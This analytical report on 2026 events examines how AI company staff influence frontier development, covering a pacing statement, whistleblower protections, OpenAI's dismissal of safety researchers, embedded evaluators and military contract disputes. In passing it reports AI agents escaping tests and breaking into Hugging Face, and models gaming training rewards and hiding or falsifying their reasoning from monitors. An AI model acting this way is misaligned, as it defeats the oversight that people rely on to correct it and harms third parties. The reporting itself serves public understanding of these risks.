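His effect on managers is harder to establish. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and within days he published his September essay calling for a slower pace. But in the essay he attributes his change of mind to faster AI progress and the break-in at Hugging Face, and he had signed a statement about pacing six weeks before Coxon left. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for slowing down. Coxon may have influenced when Amodei spoke and how urgently, but managers at both companies were already moving towards support for a slower pace.

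Politicians used the resignation mostly to promote bills they already supported. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it when he said he would introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, but Common Dreams reported that he and Representative Greg Casar had announced that plan the week before. Sumsub's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safeguards After Researcher’s Warning* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch" bill. Fortune criticised Coxon for not offering the public a course of action. He had asked other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down.

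Frontier training continued. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun on 28 August to train a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model.

### Choosing a different employer

Researchers who leave one frontier developer often join another, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such moves do not remove labour from the race, but they can change what companies offer to attract people.

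This mechanism underlies Amodei's account of recruits who tell the companies they turned down which practice determined their choice. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that the method works "almost without fail" once a few have given the same reason. He calls the practice only "X" and doesn't name the companies. To check his claim, an outsider would need to know which candidates gave which reason and whether the rejected company then changed anything, but competing firms hold that information.

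SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. This fits Amodei's claim that Anthropic attracts people from its rivals, but it does not show that they came for its safety practices, since Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were rising in value. Belfield cites evidence on motives from a small British survey in 2019, in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

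Even if Amodei is right, competition for recruits probably spreads cheap practices more easily than expensive ones. At the earlier figure of $5 million per researcher, a company that expects to lose ten recruits should be willing to spend up to $50 million to keep them. It might publish a risk report or give its safety team more computing power, but it would not accept a delay costing $100 million.

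Hiring also has a drawback for anyone who wants a slower race. Amodei says a company's example influences others more when it is in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. A researcher who joins the most careful company may improve the industry's habits while also helping that company build stronger models. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and after four months there he was not persuaded that the move was a good enough answer.

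### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* used a different kind of pressure, since its signatories kept their jobs and many of them ran the companies. It says that leading developers think they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks only that the US government support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "pace the frontier" when AI development is automated. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

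By the end of the first day, 28 July, 1,134 people had signed. The count soon rose to 1,171, then to 1,324 according to Willison, and later to 1,386. About four-fifths of the eventual signatories had therefore signed on the first day. The organisers had evidently recruited most of them beforehand, and the publicity brought in comparatively few colleagues who had been waiting to see who else would sign.

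Support was uneven across companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a tally that Andrew Trask made that evening, using LinkedIn for the size of each workforce:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares understate support among researchers because the workforce figures include sales, legal and other staff. The great majority of employees did not sign, though some may never have seen the statement.

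The senior names were more striking than the total. Amodei signed with four other Anthropic co-founders, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, were on the longer list. thezvi considered Elon Musk's xAI the one conspicuous absence. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed even though his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the idea. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch, reports that Zuckerberg argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger.

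### What a public list of names can do

John Schulman's reason for signing was that the statement helps establish common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that 80 researchers at a company would each refuse to work on a dangerous training run, but only if at least 50 others refused too. If each thinks that only a few colleagues agree, all 80 keep working. A private survey that told each of them the true number would help, but each would still wonder whether the others had seen and believed it. A public list removes that doubt because everyone can read it and knows that everyone else can too.

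The July list did this only for the weak proposition that the tools should exist. Signing it did not show that someone would refuse any work, and the signatories' other remarks suggest they would have disagreed about when to use the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown might become necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another colleague said he was not in favour of stopping. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous to the public, so a colleague who wanted to organise something riskier could not tell who they were.

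The list may have been more useful between companies than within them. A developer under moderate pressure will slow down only if it trusts its rival to do the same. If the rival's chief scientist signs, the developer has some reason to trust the rival, but not much, because the signature doesn't commit the rival to anything.

Managers took up the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies on the day it came out, and Amodei's September essay uses the statement's central phrase and links to it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman went through three industry proposals for pacing with OpenAI's employees. Nolan connects the staff's concerns to the training pauses at both companies, though the more immediate cause was that models had broken out of their tests.

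### Earlier letters asked for more

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, Musk among the best known, but the laboratories did not pause. Huxiu attributes this partly to the fact that outsiders organised the letter and the central figures at the leading companies did not take part. iFeng's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026) recalls that Altman said at the time that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. By July 2026 he was saying that the industry might have to pace itself.

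In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it alongside politicians and celebrities from the left and right.

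Unlike each of these earlier requests, the 2026 request would not stop anything by itself, which is probably a large part of why company leaders could sign it. Timing matters too, because the danger was mostly a forecast in 2023, whereas the 2026 statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company. It is hard to say how many of the 1,386 would have signed the older texts if asked again that week.

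### Objections to the statement

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The signatories had answered in advance that no company can slow alone without losing ground to the rest. That reply is fair for the frontier as a whole, and companies that tried to agree on a joint slowdown could also run into antitrust law. It is weaker for steps that would set a company back only modestly, such as letting in outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to by itself in September. Schulman recognized this weakness and wrote that he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

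One of thezvi's readers argued that staff letters work when they press managers who depend on the staff, as when OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023. A letter to the US government lacks that leverage, the reader said, because officials lose nothing when an AI researcher is unhappy. The reader compared the situation to that of the physicists who petitioned against nuclear weapons and found that building the bomb had given them little say over it. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed. He wrote that officials know they don't understand the field, and that a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

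The administration's first response supported the pessimistic view. Six weeks after the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He did not address the signatories' request for international work on tools that could make a joint slowdown possible.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, thought the statement's wording was far too soft. He objected to opening with AI's potential benefits when many experts see a substantial chance of catastrophe. He argued that engineers who disagreed that badly about a bridge would close it. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. Soares was sure that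 every company's communications team had fought over the text, but he offered no evidence. In thezvi's judgement, using the word "stop" would have lost the statement a lot of signatures. Both could be right, since the wording that attracted the most senior people also committed them to the least.

Some critics also suspect that the statement serves the companies already in the lead. Huxiu quotes critics who thought that leading laboratories, having lost some of their lead, wanted regulation to rewrite the rules. Altman said that any pacing scheme would have to avoid looking like collusion between the laboratories or like regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. In a reply on X to a similar charge, Amodei rejected the idea that people must choose between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and distributing it widely. He pointed out that many people outside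 Silicon Valley think of regulation as a limit on corporate power.

The statement is too vague to settle this, because it proposes no rule that could favour anybody. The companies' lobbying is better evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states. A company trying to burden smaller rivals might have welcomed audits, since it could afford them more easily. OpenAI's behaviour fits better with the other criticism, that a company gives up very little by endorsing a distant international effort. It also shows that employees who want a slowdown cannot assume their employer's lobbyists are working for one.

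### Whether automation weakens staff

Belfield thought researchers would lose power if replacements became plentiful. He had graduates in mind, but AI agents may fill that role sooner. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. Employees of AI companies will probably lose their leverage over time, according to thezvi, who urged them to organise while they still had it.

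Neither figure is the share of its researchers that a company could do without. The 46% covers tasks that people selected, and an agent that fails more than half the time needs somebody to catch its failures. OpenAI's agents also completed 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users. A threat to quit would therefore carry less weight from someone who mostly monitors training runs than from someone who writes serving code.

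In the short run, automation could even give some researchers more leverage over their employer. Suppose a company loses $5 million whenever a researcher leaves, so it would accept a $100 million delay only if it expected more than 20 to leave otherwise. If agents can take over half of each departing researcher's work, the loss falls to $2.5 million and the threshold rises to 40. But if each researcher directs agents that would stall without that person, a departure might cost $10 million, and the threshold would fall to 10. Researchers would keep this extra leverage only while colleagues could not easily take over their agents, which depends on how much of the work only they understand.

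The staff who choose research problems and judge the results will probably keep their bargaining power longest, because Anthropic's own tests still found its models unreliable at this work. There are far fewer of them than engineers, and many are senior, with large shareholdings and management duties. A small group can coordinate more easily than a thousand signatories, but it can also be easier for a company to buy off. A walkout by engineers would put less pressure on the company than it once could.

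## Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and dismissals

Even if a company can replace an employee's work, the employee still knows what they learned there. Much of the most worrying behaviour occurs in models that no outsider has used, so staff are often the only people who could warn anyone about it. An employee who sees a problem usually tells a manager first. If the manager does nothing, the employee can go to an outside evaluator, a regulator or a reporter, and hope that one of them gets a board, a court or a legislature to respond.

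The warning can stop anywhere along that route. The manager may have a launch date to meet. The employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would lose value if the warning spread. Company rules may leave it unclear what staff can tell an evaluator, and whoever finally hears the warning may have no authority over model training. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, took his objections to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Turner sent him 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

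### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had stopped trusting OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

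The next month Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the AI risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. The group asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism of the company and to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They argued that staff who had tried such channels without success should be free to go public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

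### What whistleblower law protects

California adopted part of this in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a danger, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

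The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report.

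The act leaves out most of the workforce because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in pretraining, as Coxon was, would probably not qualify. California's older whistleblower law covers nearly all employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with power to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. The attorney general can seek fines under the act but cannot use it to halt a training run.

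Federal securities law fills a small part of the gap. Anthropic is now a listed company, so the law protects staff who report that it misled investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. New York City was considering a similar reward in October 2026. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines on AI companies that break the law.

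### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

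OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of it may have gone to an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face, or give details.

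The day before, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of the company's oversight bodies. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The three wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

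Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had permission to access it for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove that access. She also said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people or other programs check it for signs of misbehaviour, but newer designs may make this harder. Balesni said board members and senior executives knew about his work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about a less monitorable design at OpenAI.

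The two sides may be describing some of the same conduct. Both could be sincere if OpenAI regards a message to METR as a leak and Korbak regards it as his job. The company has a legitimate reason to keep training methods secret, because a leak could help its rivals go faster, which most safety researchers would not want. But OpenAI says its policies were clear, and the researchers say they were still changing. The best evidence on that point would be the text of the policies from August and September, which neither side quoted.

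SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is right. They probably count as covered employees, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR, and they described their contacts with METR as ordinary collaboration rather than reports of a danger.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure.

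### Whether the firings frightened other staff

A dismissal can silence colleagues even if it was justified. Suppose that losing a job would cost a researcher $3 million in pay and shares, and that the researcher puts the chance of dismissal for discussing a problem with an evaluator at 1%. The expected cost is $30,000. If the firings raise that estimate to 10%, the expected cost rises to $300,000, and the researcher may decide to say nothing. Clear rules would lower the perceived risk for anyone who follows them, so Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

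They also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They were well placed to know, but they were one side of the dispute and gave no examples, perhaps to protect the people concerned. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November.

Staff also kept talking to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. These accounts are good evidence that the firings did not stop leaks, but they do little to show that staff felt free to speak, since frightened people are especially likely to ask for anonymity. The firings may have made staff less willing to raise concerns openly and more willing to do so in secret. A count of internal safety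 reports before and after October would be better evidence, but only the company could supply it.

According to these sources, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. They said the models were getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

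Mills does not say how many of the sources were current employees or how many held each view, so the article cannot show what most staff think. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This concession is important because some people at the companies favoured reserving the strongest models for internal use, where those models could still help build their successors.

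### Testimony in New York

Three former employees warned the New York City Council on 5 October. Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena, which makes it harder for a former employer to accuse a witness of volunteering secrets. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) linked to the testimony of an "Anthropic whistleblower." This must be Coxon, since *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed no other former Anthropic employee among the witnesses.

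Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He also said that staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully. People inside a company could test that claim more easily than his forecast. It seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that human code review had become a bottleneck, but both could be true if reviewers have started to skim because they have too much code to read. Kokotajlo said OpenAI had taken days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet before the Hugging Face break-in.

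Council Speaker Julie Menin asked the companies' representatives to put a number on the worst-case risk, and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", but OpenAI's staff can quote it to their managers as a public standard. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Stan reports that Menin planned to go to court.

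The council was considering ten bills, including one to require outside approval for AI systems in the city. The council can probably influence how businesses use AI in New York, but it has little influence over how a company in California trains a model. Menin also invited current employees to come forward confidentially, but this does not give the council more power to act on what they report.

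### Evaluators inside the companies

An employee's warning has more effect if an outsider can check it. Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting them verify that it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for checking any promise to slow down and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

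Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members had company computers, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it could require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

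METR once explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The AI companies involved in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which private information METR could disclose. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on anything the company had removed.

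Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. The November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the limited projects fell short of Altman's promise.

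Apollo's terms also restrict what employees can achieve by talking to it. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that a worried employee has to point Apollo to evidence it can check.

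### What evaluators can do without legal power

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order it to stop a dangerous practice. A bank cannot dismiss examiners because it dislikes their findings. These powers do not guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems.

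Evaluators embedded at AI companies have access but no power to stop a training run, and a company can decline to renew their agreement. Their independence depends partly on their funding. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that the group takes no payment for assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to stop working with a company. But it would then lose the access that makes its work valuable.

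Evaluators' main leverage is therefore publicity. A company may fix a problem to avoid a bad report, and a heavily redacted report can be a warning sign, but only if careful companies rarely redact. Suppose outsiders see a 20% chance that a company's safety work is inadequate, and that an inadequate company would redact the key evidence 70% of the time. A redaction then raises the chance of inadequacy to 64% if adequate companies redact such evidence 10% of the time, but only to 23% if they redact it 60% of the time because they fear helping rivals.

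Companies have commercial reasons to redact evidence, and outside groups can be a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems in 2026, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A government inspector bound by secrecy could see the redacted evidence without publishing it, and a law could let that inspector order a delay. Without such a law, an evaluator who finds a serious danger has to persuade the company's managers or report as much as the evaluation agreement allows.

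## Refusals to do military work

AI staff and companies can refuse to supply a customer whose plans they object to. The best-known refusals involve armed forces, which have enough money that another supplier usually wants the work. These refusals therefore show how well the replacement objection applies in practice.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage. Google helped the military build it with TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, under a contract worth about $9 million. Google said that the system only flagged images for people to review and that the work was "non-offensive".

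Many employees first heard of the contract in early 2018, through internal discussions and then the press. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About 3,100 had signed by early April, and more than 4,000 eventually did. Around a dozen resigned. Nine engineers in the cloud division also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win classified work, and managers postponed the feature.

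On 1 June the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not seek a new Maven contract when the existing one ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. He said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

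The protest therefore changed a contract and a company policy, but it did not stop Maven. Palantir took over Google's part, and the project's budget grew from $70 million to $221 million in 2020. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit on Palantir's Maven software to $1.3 billion. By then the software combined satellite images, radar and many other kinds of data to help officers choose targets. During the war with Iran in 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that the software, which was running on Anthropic's language model Claude, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

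Maven might have grown faster with Google, which was among the best in the world at image recognition in 2018. Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. Any delay was short enough that the project still became central to American targeting within eight years.

### How long Google's pledge lasted

Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained the decision by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. This was a large change for Hassabis. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and DeepMind's other founders had obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology.

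Staff had less influence by 2024. In May of that year nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google kept the contracts. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each accepted a new Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff.

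The pledge lasted less than seven years. Managers wrote it under pressure from employees, and no law or contract stopped them from deleting it when the pressure eased and rivals were competing for the same customers. Such a promise is worth most in the first few years, while the people who demanded it are still there and organised.

### Cloud services for Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. That October more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter against it. They wanted the companies to cancel the whole contract because the Israeli military could use the services against Palestinians.

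Google could let Maven lapse after a year or so, but Nimbus was a long contract, and its terms reportedly barred suppliers from cutting off particular government bodies. The Nimbus protesters were asking managers to break an agreement and lose much more money than they had over Maven. In April 2024 some of them occupied Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine, and Google dismissed about 50 people, saying they had disrupted its workplaces. It also said Nimbus was not directed at weapons or intelligence work. The contract continued, and Google did not change its policy in the protesters' favour.

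Microsoft employees demanded that the company end all business with the Israeli military. Microsoft fired two employees who organised a vigil in October 2024 and two who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025. In May 2025, it said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

In August the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Protesters then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired at least four more people. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because the company's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians. The rest of Microsoft's business with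 the Israeli military continued.

Smith credited the *Guardian*'s reporting, not the protests. The reporters had used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company, so insiders contributed mainly by supplying evidence. It helped that Microsoft already had a rule it could enforce in response. The occupation may have made the matter more urgent, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the news reports.

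Unit 8200 lost a supplier but probably little capability. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to store them on Amazon's.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's refusal in 2026 came from the company itself and was much narrower than what Google's staff had asked for in 2018. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 under terms that always banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic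 agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for refusing work on domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei feared that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this. He said weapons that choose and attack targets without a person might prove critical to national defence, and he did not object to them in principle. But he considered current models too unreliable to control them, and had offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

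The department was also losing trust in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive interpreted a question from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's use in a military raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern about specific operations.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied it was essential to it. He refused the terms on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

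The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with worries. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. The earlier model of a race included a penalty for racing, *k*, but here the government penalized restraint, and other companies could see how large the penalty was.

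### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth's main argument was that voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and can vote him out, but cannot remove the head of an AI company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him that officers would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception during an operation. If that is what Anthropic proposed, a commander would have had good reason to refuse it. An armed force that buys from many companies would also struggle to plan around a different set of moral rules from each.

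Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said that to his knowledge the two exceptions had never hindered its work. A company that states its terms in advance also has much less power than the word "veto" suggests, because the customer can buy elsewhere. And Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms, since it could not see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

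The appeal to lawful use also has a weakness, because the government writes some of the rules it promises to follow. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive it can change without asking Congress. Congress could settle both of Anthropic's exceptions by law, which would address Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives and Amodei's about outdated rules.

Employees argue instead that they are responsible for their own part in the work. Google's staff wrote in 2018 that the company could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. An election does not oblige an engineer to build a weapon, any more than it obliges a citizen to enlist. The democratic argument is also weaker for the services that Microsoft cut off, because the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot vote in Israel's national elections.

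### Two courts reach different results

The department used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled most of them illegal on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", and had given it no chance to respond first. The evidence included an email of 4 March in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had formally designated the company a risk the day before. Lin also said that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

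The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. handled the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the court left it in force, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage military purchasing during a war and thought the harm to one company was relatively contained. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

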